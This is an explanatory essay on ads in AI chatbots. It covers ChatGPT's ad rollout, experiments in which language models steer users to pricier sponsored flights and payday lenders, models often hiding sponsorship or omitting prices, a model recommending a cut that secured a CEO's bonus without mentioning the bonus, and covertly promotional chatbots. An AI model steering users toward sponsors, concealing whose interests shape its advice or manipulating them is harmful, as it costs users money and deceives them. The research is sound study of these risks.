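By 2024, Microsoft had begun serving ads in its Bing chatbot, and Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat history to personalise ads, according to *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Google added ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. It is the most useful case here because users have most reason to expect loyalty from a general assistant like ChatGPT, and because its maker, OpenAI, has published rules about what advertisers can buy.

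### Suggestions that users took for ads

OpenAI first ran into trouble over advertising in early December 2025, when people who paid for ChatGPT complained of promotional messages for companies such as Peloton and Target (Storyboard18, *OpenAI addresses user complaints over "promotional messages" in ChatGPT*). OpenAI said the messages were not ads. It had opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps in October and was experimenting with ways to suggest them. *OpenAI turns off ChatGPT app suggestions* quotes the company as saying the suggestions had "no financial component". One of the people who had complained replied, "Don't insult your paying users."

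Two executives then responded differently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said there were no live tests of ads and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote on 5 December that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling and that "we fell short". OpenAI turned the suggestions off. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*, Chen said the company would make them more precise and look for a way to let users reduce or disable them.

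In the experiments with the accountant, denial worked well for a candidate whom the audit later cleared. Turley's denial seems to have worked less well, perhaps because he denied something that many subscribers weren't alleging. They could see the messages, and *OpenAI turns off ChatGPT app suggestions* reports that they cared less about whether anyone had paid for them than about finding anything that resembled an ad in a paid product. A few angry posts can't show how many subscribers felt this way, but they were enough to make OpenAI withdraw the feature.

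### From a test to 89 countries

OpenAI was already working on real ads. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes a "code red" directive of 2 December, which postponed advertising so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. The delay lasted about six weeks.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a new plan that cost $8 a month (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push*, 2026). The more expensive plans would stay free of ads, according to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that, most importantly, ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

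OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, under rules set out in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Each ad is labelled as sponsored and appears apart from the answer. OpenAI picks ads that match the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but don't see the chats. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18. People on the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

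Under these rules, someone who asks ChatGPT about laptops might see a labelled laptop ad below the answer, but the answer itself should be the same as if there were no advertisers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, this is ordinary advertising and not paid steering. Users can't check, because they never see the answer they would have received without advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT selects ads in a separate system from the one that writes replies. That makes it harder for an advertiser to affect an answer by accident, but it does not stop a company from training a later model to dwell on subjects that attract advertisers, which a user would have little chance of noticing.

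By late March, OpenAI's US ad test was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million from over 600 advertisers, according to The Star's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate at $1 billion. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In November, OpenAI made deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unsold ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

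The ads have also become more varied. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a more visual format in October. A larger change came in September, when OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent resembles the assistant on a manufacturer's website, which nobody expects to recommend a competitor. But users reach it with one click from an assistant whose answers OpenAI promises are independent, so some may trust the agent as they trust the assistant.

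Other vendors have moved away from advertising. Perplexity, an AI search company, sold sponsored suggestions for what a user might ask next, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes as reportedly phased out. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Users can check most of that pledge by looking at the screen, but OpenAI's promise concerns something they can't see, and they couldn't see a secret commission under either promise.

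### A flight to Mumbai

A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model can tell the model who its sponsors are. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what 23 models do with that information.

In the first test, the researchers told each model that it was a booking assistant on a travel site with three sponsoring airlines, picked at random, and mildly encouraged it to favor the sponsors. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, one for $500 to $700 and the other, from a sponsor, for $1,200 to $1,500. Details such as the user's occupation suggested that the user was either well off or struggling. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, each model responded 100 times for every type of user, both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

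Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it less often to users who seemed to be struggling, but 8 of the 23 still recommended it to them in more than half of cases. Only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude 4.5 Opus (27%) did so less than 30% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate for well-off users by an average of 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for struggling users by 9 points, although the decrease was within the margin of error.

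Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, to see which of them the models responded to. They described a model's behaviour with this formula:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor is α, while β measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user and γ how much it responds to the commission. Because the extra cost is divided by wealth, an extra $700 counts ten times as much for someone with $5,000 as for someone with $50,000.

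Most models recommended the sponsor at a moderate or high baseline rate, and most responded to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, so a higher one did not reliably increase recommendations. Wu and colleagues note, however, that some models already chose the sponsor so often that the rate had little room to rise. This pattern looks more like compliance with a hint than an effort to earn the company more money. The distinction may not matter much to the traveller, who pays hundreds of dollars extra in either case.

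The models made some allowance for users' hardship, but some of the results are still hard to defend. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when users could afford neither.

### Pushing, hiding and harming

In the second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of trials with struggling users when it reasoned first, and in about 88% of trials across all conditions. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but a model can also mislead users by leaving out information. On average, when models brought up the sponsored flight, they omitted its price 21% of the time and did not disclose that it was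 sponsored 65% of the time.

In a third test, models had instructions to promote certain companies when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The companies were paid study services for a student with a maths problem, and payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, for someone in financial trouble. The table compares four models and gives ranges where results varied by user or reasoning style.

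| Model | Praised the sponsored flight above the requested one | Did not reveal the sponsorship | Advertised a study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model did well on every measure. Grok promoted the sponsor most strongly but was the most likely of the four to reveal the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended a payday lender or promoted the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned that flight, it rarely revealed that the airline was paying. Grok might even be the best of the four on this test for a user who fears hidden motives more than pushy promotion.

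All the models tried to solve the maths problem themselves instead of sending the student elsewhere, so the added promotion probably did little harm. The payday loans are more worrying, because the instructions asked for promotion only where it would help the user, and it is hard to see how an expensive loan helps someone who already can't pay their bills.

Better instructions may not fix this. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning made fewer sponsored recommendations even when the instructions favoured the company.

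### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. They recommended payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted a response as recommending a lender if it contained a company name or one of a few general terms, so a warning against a lender would also count. They estimate from a sample that this inflated the results by less than 2%.

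The replication supports the broad finding better than the exact percentages. Maier and colleagues report a GPT-3.5 baseline of 0.81, close to the original 0.86, but the match may be weaker than it looks. They convert 0.86 into a probability of about 70%, whereas Wu and colleagues appear to report 0.86 as a probability already.

They also tried four things a user might say to avoid a sponsored recommendation. The most effective was asking for a neutral comparison table before any advice, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The models evidently had the information needed for a fair comparison and could use it when asked.

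That is useful to know, but it depends on the model having information about both flights. A table would not help a laptop buyer if the assistant searched only the shops that paid, because the cheaper listing would not be in it. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think to ask. Maier and colleagues suggest that price-comparison sites and better public knowledge of AI could limit sponsored recommendations in general, but they don't expect either to deal with harmful products such as payday loans.

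### Test prompts and real products

These results describe what a model does when its instructions name its sponsors. According to OpenAI, the part of ChatGPT that writes answers does not receive such instructions, so GPT-5.1's 94% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT interrupts purchases. The finding is much more relevant to a travel site or shop that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.1 and writes its own instructions. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that websites, as well as the companies that train models, should be responsible for how their chatbots behave.

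Real products differ from the tests in other ways. They may add search tools, a memory of the user or filters that block some recommendations, and vendors replace their models every few months. The Mumbai traveller had two options, far fewer than the hundreds available to someone shopping for a laptop. Nobody in these tests bought anything, and a real traveller who saw both prices might well ignore the recommendation and take the cheaper flight.

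Small technical choices can also change the results greatly. Both teams used a second AI model as a judge to classify most answers. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues allowed their judge too few words to finish its reasoning, and the sponsored share came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. Another mistake gave the judge access to a model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. The judge therefore classified the user as aware of them, and the rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%. A vendor that made similar mistakes when testing its own assistant could sincerely believe it had no problem.

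### Whom an assistant answers to

A vendor might not need to mention sponsors for its assistant to favour them. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model favours the person it reports to without being told to. Eight models each played an adviser at an invented company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The models had to recommend how much to cut from a planned investment, such as a research programme. Cutting it would raise income now but reduce growth later.

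Two sentences in the instructions changed between trials, so that the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. All the models were also told to be objective. In half of the trials, the company was on course to reach the target, and in the other half it was set to fall $30,000 short.

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1% of the investment's budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor and 3.5% for those that reported to the board. The difference between the chief executive and auditor groups was not quite significant at the usual level, but the difference between the chief executive group and the other two combined was. When the investment had no effect on the bonus, putting the bonus at risk did not detectably change the recommended cut.

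In a more convincing follow-up experiment, all the models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The threat to the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's.

The effect is small and did not appear in every model. Five of the eight recommended significantly larger cuts when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, while models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. After trial runs, So and Imas chose the eight to include models they expected to respond strongly and others they expected to respond weakly, so the average is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

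This experiment includes no advertiser, but the chief executive's position is rather like a vendor's. If the result carries over, merely identifying the company an assistant works for might tilt its advice slightly towards that company's revenue. The vendor could then say truthfully that it had never told the assistant to steer anyone. In one example that So and Imas print, a model reasoned that the cut would secure the bonus but that this should not drive the decision. It then sent an explanation that recommended the cut without mentioning the bonus. This single case does not prove that the bonus caused the recommendation, but a user who received such an explanation could not tell whose interests had shaped it.

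*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture of assistants that have not been given anything to sell. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a company that tracks how AI systems answer questions about brands, looked at 279 requests for advice in old conversations with ChatGPT-type models. About 23% of the replies contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", but none contained a sales phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter sample of 56 people who clearly wanted to buy something also had no sales phrases in the replies. Tannenbaum argues that not trying to close a sale is appropriate for an assistant that is supposed to be on the buyer's side.

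The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, so they could serve as a baseline for later comparisons. But the absence of sales talk is a poor test for steering, because an assistant can serve a paying retailer just by calling the more expensive laptop the best choice.

Tannenbaum also gave a small OpenAI model five invented shopping problems, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales representative proposed a concrete next step in all five cases, and the assistant did so in two. Each clearly identified the right product in three. Five cases are too few to conclude much from, but the results suggest that changing a model's role can make it pushier without improving its choices.

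### Ads that half the users missed

Users can react to steering only if they know about it. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested whether people notice ads inside answers by building a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product recommendations into its replies. The chatbot inferred each person's interests and personality from the conversation, then picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a notice in the corner of the screen.

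Even with the notice, 49% did not detect any ads. Many people saw that the chatbot mentioned products but did not think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the notice. Some asked the chatbot about the ads or how it made money, though a vendor could decide how it answers.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, perhaps because a named product made the advice sound more specific. The ads did not improve the underlying model, which scored about 2% worse on some standard tests of ability when it had to include them. When the ads were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

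When participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called ads of this kind deceptive, manipulative and predatory. They were angry about at least two things, the use of their conversations to target them and advertising through something that presents itself as an assistant. The first is the privacy concern that also made people feel betrayed by data leaks. Nobody had to buy a product, so participants lost no money, and the experiment can't show how much angrier they would have been after losing $200.

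The experiment also measured opinions, not what people did next. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises a larger study by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants made real choices among e-books. The researchers had randomly designated some of the books as "sponsored". Many more people chose the sponsored books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when ordinary search results placed them prominently.

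Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar, but the researchers found no significant difference. The sponsored books may have been as enjoyable as the others, which is fairly likely when sponsorship is random. The result may also have been too imprecise to reveal a modest loss. In the laptop case, the buyer is clearly worse off, because they pay more for the same machine.

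An assistant could also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* explores this idea with simulated shoppers. If an assistant asks a laptop buyer about screen quality but never about price, the expensive model can best match the buyer's stated preferences. A label on the final recommendation would do little to expose how the questions steered the buyer.

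### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that ads would make people trust an AI assistant considerably less. In an Ipsos poll, 63% of American adults said they would trust AI search results less if they contained ads. In a much smaller survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), respondents also worried about trust and about ads they might not recognise. But people answering such questions only imagine an ad and say whether they approve. They lose nothing by disapproving, and "less" can mean anything from slight irritation to giving up the assistant for good.

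Research on what people would pay is closer to a real decision. According to Tannenbaum's summary, Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce willingness to pay for products an AI recommends, relative to products a human recommends. This seems to conflict with Kormylo's experiment, in which a warning about self-interest put people off Brandon but not the algorithm. One possible explanation is that a seller's profit motive gives people someone to suspect of greed, which Kormylo's warning about the algorithm did not. The two studies also measured different things, and a shopper can keep asking an assistant for advice while becoming less willing to pay for what it suggests.

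OpenAI's figures show little sign of a backlash. On 26 March, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. It did not explain what the metrics were. According to The Star, about 85% of users could be shown ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. If the metrics covered everyone, a five-point fall among a fifth of users would have lowered the average by only one point, which could easily be missed. OpenAI also had an interest in reporting good news because it was about to expand the test to other countries.

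OpenAI's user numbers are harder to dismiss. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI was already reporting record numbers of weekly and monthly users around the time the ads arrived, although it did not separate free users from paying ones. It counted more than 1 billion weekly users in August and 1.2 billion in October. Such growth would have been very unlikely if 63% of people had acted on a serious loss of trust.

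These totals could still hide some departures. ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads, and new users abroad could have replaced Americans who left. The totals also don't show how many people cancelled a subscription. A dislike of ads could even increase subscriptions, because the simplest way to avoid ads is to buy one of the more expensive plans. Some people who still use ChatGPT every week may also have stopped asking it what to buy.

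At Wells Fargo, too, most existing customers stayed, but the number of new accounts fell sharply. ChatGPT's totals show no comparable drop. This probably has less to do with people's tolerance of AI than with the fact that Wells Fargo's employees acted in secret, whereas OpenAI announced its ads in advance and labelled them.

### A label or a secret

Subscribers were angry about app suggestions in December 2025, although OpenAI said nobody had paid for them. When OpenAI introduced paid ads in February 2026, its internal metrics showed no harm to trust. Complaints on social media are hard to compare with a company's internal metrics, so the contrast may be partly an illusion. But it makes sense if people judge an ad mainly by what they were led to expect. The December suggestions appeared without explanation in a product that people paid for. OpenAI announced the February ads three weeks ahead,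 labeled them, and did not show them to subscribers on the more expensive plans.

Most of the evidence about real users therefore concerns labelled ads, which people may dislike as they dislike television ads. Labelled ads interrupt and use personal data, but users can see who is selling to them and ignore the ad. Users who find the ads tiresome have no reason to doubt the answer above the ad, as long as the promise that ads don't influence answers is believable. The Ipsos finding may reflect this kind of dislike, or a suspicion that ads would change the results.

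In the experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, people preferred the answers with unlabelled ads until they learned about the advertising. A vendor that tracked only satisfaction scores would see them rise and might conclude that users were happy. But it couldn't use those scores to predict how users would react if the advertising leaked, because the users who gave them didn't know the answers contained ads.

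Labels don't entirely separate disclosed advertising from hidden advertising. Half of the participants who had a notice on their screen still missed the ads. If they later found out, some might feel as deceived as those who had no notice, even though theirs was in the corner of the screen. That notice may also have been easier to overlook than ChatGPT's labels, because it was separate from the advertising, which was part of the answer itself. A separate ad box is simple to label, but a label inside a recommendation has to identify which sentence an advertiser paid for and what the assistant would have written without the payment.

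## What the evidence predicts when an assistant is caught

A laptop buyer who catches an assistant recommending a sponsor's listing over a better one doesn't know whether the assistant made a mistake or steers users whenever a sponsor is involved. The buyer's reaction should depend on how likely steering now seems and on what odds of good advice the buyer demands. A small model can combine these two factors, although its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

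### Two bad recommendations

Here, an assistant is loyal if it ignores sponsors and disloyal if it favours them. Suppose a user starts out 95% sure that the assistant is loyal. When a sponsor is involved, a loyal assistant gives the worse, sponsored option 2% of the time, by mistake, and a disloyal one gives it 60% of the time. The 95% and the 2% are guesses, but the 60% fits tests by Wu and colleagues, in which 18 of 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

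Bayes' rule gives the user's belief in loyalty after one bad recommendation:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.019 / 0.049 ≈ 0.39

The odds that the assistant was loyal started at 19 to 1. A disloyal assistant is 30 times as likely as a loyal one to give the bad option, so each discovery divides the odds by 30. After two discoveries, the odds are 19 to 900, a probability of about 2%.

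If L is the probability a user assigns to the assistant being loyal, the chance of good advice on the next sponsored question is 0.98 × L + 0.40 × (1 − L).

| Bad recommendations discovered | Belief in loyalty | Chance of good advice on the next sponsored question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 39% | 62% |
| 2 | 2% | 41% |

In the experiments by Bohnet and colleagues, Americans on average required at least a 32% chance of a good outcome to accept a lottery and 54% to trust a person. After one discovery, the user's 62% exceeds both thresholds. After two, the 41% exceeds only the lottery threshold, so a user who treats the assistant as a device keeps asking it about purchases, while one who treats it as a betrayer stops.

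The user who treats the assistant as a device never stops using it, because even an assistant known to be disloyal gives good advice 40% of the time. This user would leave only if the steering rate were above 68%. Grok 4.1 Fast would pass that threshold, since it recommended the expensive flight in 83% of Wu and colleagues' trials.

In the other branch, the 41% is only 9 points above the odds people demand from a lottery, so the user leaves only if fear of betrayal raises the odds they demand by more than 9 points. The size of that increase is disputed. The original American experiment found 22 points, and later ones found an average of about 2. Individuals differed widely, so some users would probably leave while others stayed.

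Both thresholds also come from a game with particular payoffs. Someone who can compare laptop prices in ten minutes has a good alternative to taking advice, and would want better odds before trusting any adviser.

Experiments with machines mostly suggest that users would treat the assistant as a device. *Till Tech Do Us Part* and Delle Foglie and colleagues both found less aversion to betrayal by a machine than by a person. Participants in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* trusted an AI less, but they also expected it to behave worse. In the model, that expectation is part of the starting belief of 95%, not the threshold.

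The user's reaction depends heavily on how often they expect a loyal assistant to make mistakes. If they think a loyal assistant gives the bad option 10% of the time, then after catching the assistant doing so twice, they still see a 35% chance that it is loyal and a 57% chance that its advice will be good, which is acceptable even to someone who fears betrayal. A reputation for mistakes would therefore make users less suspicious of a disloyal assistant. A leaked contract with the retailer would be much harder to attribute to error.

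### Why good service repairs so little

After two discoveries, the user's belief that the assistant is loyal has to rise from 2% to 24% for the chance of good advice to return to 0.54. A good answer raises that belief only to the extent that a loyal assistant is more likely than a disloyal one to give it.

Suppose an independent checker confirms that a sponsor was involved and that the advice was good. If a loyal assistant passes this test 98% of the time and a disloyal one passes 40% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds that the assistant is loyal by 2.45, and four passes multiply them by about 36.

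Ordinary use is much less informative. Suppose one question in ten involves a sponsor, the user can't tell which, and a disloyal assistant otherwise performs like a loyal one. The loyal assistant then gives a good answer 98% of the time, and the disloyal one

0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.922

Each good answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is loyal by only 0.98/0.922, or about 1.06. Getting back to the 0.54 level therefore takes about 45 good answers, which is more than six weeks at one question a day. A loyal assistant has a 40% chance of answering 45 questions without a mistake, and each mistake cancels out about 22 good answers.

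The calculation also assumes that the user recognises every bad answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* points out that users cannot discount influence they cannot perceive. For the same reason, seeing no sign of influence should give them little reassurance. If the user notices only one bad answer in ten, recovery takes more than 460 answers without a visible problem. A detection rate this low may be realistic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told chatbots to promote certain e-books covertly, and only 15% of the shoppers who used these chatbots reported any bias.

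A check also can't reveal disloyalty if a disloyal assistant behaves well whenever someone checks. Asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in Maier and colleagues' tests, so it protects the buyer on that purchase. But because a disloyal assistant produces a fair table about as reliably as a loyal one, the buyer learns almost nothing about what the assistant would have recommended without the request.

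### Six predictions

The percentages in this table are rough judgments about how likely each prediction is to prove right.

| Question | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error or paid steering? | For the same loss, users pay more to punish paid steering than an honest mistake, provided they know who profited | 85% |
| Hidden or disclosed? | Steering costs a vendor more trust if users discover it than if the vendor disclosed it from the start | 70% |
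| Assistant or vendor? | Users who can penalise either one spend more on penalising the vendor | 80% |
| Do rivals suffer? | Trust in rival assistants also falls, but by less than trust in the one that steered | 80% |
| Anger or leaving? | Most angry users keep the assistant but ask it less often what to buy | 65% |
| Apology or outside checks? | Independent checks bring back more use than an apology does | 70% |

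### Punishing steering and punishing mistakes

The first prediction has the best support. When retaliation cost money, people mostly reserved it for deliberate harm. Players froze the robot Echo about twice as often when it celebrated breaking its promise as when it said it had pressed the wrong button.

The main evidence against expecting users to punish such an assistant is that a warning about self-interest did not make people use the algorithm in *Till Tech Do Us Part* any less. But that experiment measured reliance, and participants could not see anyone profiting from the algorithm's behaviour. An experiment by Schniter and colleagues comes closer to an assistant that works for someone else. Investors could send up to $10 to a trustee. The amount they sent was tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. The trustee was a person in one version and, in another, a robot that copied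 the returns people had made earlier. The third version used the same kind of robot, but another participant kept whatever it did not return.

Investors sent about $6 in all three versions, but the correlation between their anger and the money they lost varied. It was 0.60 with a human trustee, 0.28 with the robot alone and 0.42 with the robot that earned money for someone. This suggests that a human beneficiary brings back some of the anger, but the difference between the two robots could easily be due to chance. The beneficiary also only received the money. A vendor that arranges a commission has done much more, so it should provoke more anger.

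Users' later reliance on an assistant is harder to predict than whether they will punish it, because they may also abandon software that they expect to repeat its mistakes. We should therefore be less confident, perhaps 60%, that steering users for someone else's benefit also reduces later use more than an equally harmful mistake does.

### The cost of hiding it

False promises slowed the recovery of trust in the money game, and ChatGPT's announced ads seem to have caused less trouble than its unexplained app suggestions. Both suggest that concealment makes discovery more damaging, although disclosure does immediate damage of its own.

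In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100. Labeling it as AI made no real difference, since nearly everyone already knew it was AI. When the researchers showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. Because they learned about the persuasion and the planned concealment together, the experiment cannot show which they objected to.

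A small "sponsored" label seems to reduce a vendor's sales much less than getting caught does. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted it without a label, and 55.5% did when there was a label and a warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal its intent, only 40.7% chose one. A vendor that tells its assistant to hide its intent may therefore sell less than one that labels its promotions.

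The same experiment provides the best evidence against the prediction. After shoppers had decided whether to swap their book for $1, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether the promotion had been labelled, unlabelled or deliberately concealed. About 35% had kept their book at first, so the drop equals about one-seventh of that group. If people resent concealment, the share should have fallen less among shoppers who had seen the label.

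That group may not have taken in the labels, since many still failed to identify the promoted books. Giving up a book also doesn't punish the chatbot's owner. Even so, *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement for a product the user was looking for reduced trust in the AI, because it seemed less neutral. A vendor that discloses its commissions should expect to lose some trust from the start, and the prediction is only that it would lose more if users discovered commissions it had hidden.

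### Who gets the blame

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and raised their support for penalties on the campaign by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. Research on service robots points more clearly to the company. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reviews evidence that people blame such robots less for mistakes than they blame the firms that deploy them. It also describes a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants blamed an AI less than a person or a corporation whose decision had done the same harm.

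*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports that most participants wished to punish AI systems and robots themselves for causing harm, even though they doubted that this would deter anyone or give the victims justice. But expressing that wish is free, and a user who has to pay for each dollar of punishment will probably prefer a target that can lose money.

This prediction holds only if users know who the vendor is. When a travel site builds its assistant on another company's model, an overcharged traveller may recognise only the model's name. The traveller could then blame the model's developer for instructions that the travel site wrote.

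### Rival assistants

After Madoff's fraud and the Wells Fargo scandal, people also avoided firms that had done nothing wrong. Manoli and colleagues tested whether one AI's misconduct similarly hurts opinions of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble for their poor results. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Readers of the first version thought worse of chatbot or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about, and the effect was about as large for both.

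In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, but a human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. Incompetence may have the same effect. Their paper describes 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, in which an AI's wrong decision about welfare payments damaged people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's wrong decision did their opinion of other humans.

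The participants all read invented stories and gave ratings, so the studies cannot show how many people would stop using a rival's assistant. Some people might instead switch to a rival, as some borrowers turned to online lenders after the Wells Fargo scandal. An AI vendor that can prove it takes no commissions might do as well as those lenders, even if people become more suspicious of AI in general. Rivals are therefore about as likely to lose users as not, although trust will probably fall.

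### Furious customers who keep the app

A disloyal assistant in the model gives good answers to 92% of questions, because most questions have nothing to do with sponsors. A user who judges it as a whole would keep it even by the 0.54 standard. A sensible user would keep using it for spreadsheets and recipes but stop asking it about laptops. A vendor that counted weekly users would not see any change.

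People may keep following an AI's advice after they come to trust it less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Explicit warnings lowered users' moral trust in the AI and made them slightly less likely to say they would return, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

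Anger doesn't reliably predict what people will do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, average anger stayed below 2 on a 7-point scale in every group, including the one that wanted heavier penalties. These participants had lost no money, so they may have had little to be angry about. The surveys of online complainants suggest that a buyer who has lost $200 might be furious for a week and then gradually use the assistant less.

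The best evidence against this prediction is that investors withdrew money from honest advisers after Madoff's fraud. Switching assistants is also easier than changing banks, since an unhappy user can open a rival in another browser tab. More users could therefore leave, especially if the rival is free and they have little saved history to lose.

### Sorry, or see for yourself

A disloyal vendor can apologise as easily as a loyal one, so an apology should barely change a user's belief in the vendor's loyalty. In the model, four checked answers would restore that belief to 0.54. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The apology in the money game had little effect, and *When Robots Say No* reports that no verbal strategy completely repaired trust in a robot's integrity.

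*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, is more favourable and cites studies in which apologies helped restore trust. Most of this research concerns errors, after which an assistant can honestly promise to improve. But Echo's apology halved retaliation, which suggests that apologising could also calm people after disloyalty. It may reduce their anger more than it restores their reliance on the assistant.

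Checks are hard to carry out in practice because steering can be difficult to identify from a conversation alone. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns users when an AI adviser is manipulating them. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the adviser's replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The team gave up on detection and had the adviser record its tactic before each reply. With that information, the interface cut the adviser's influence on beliefs by 78% in an experiment with 488 people.

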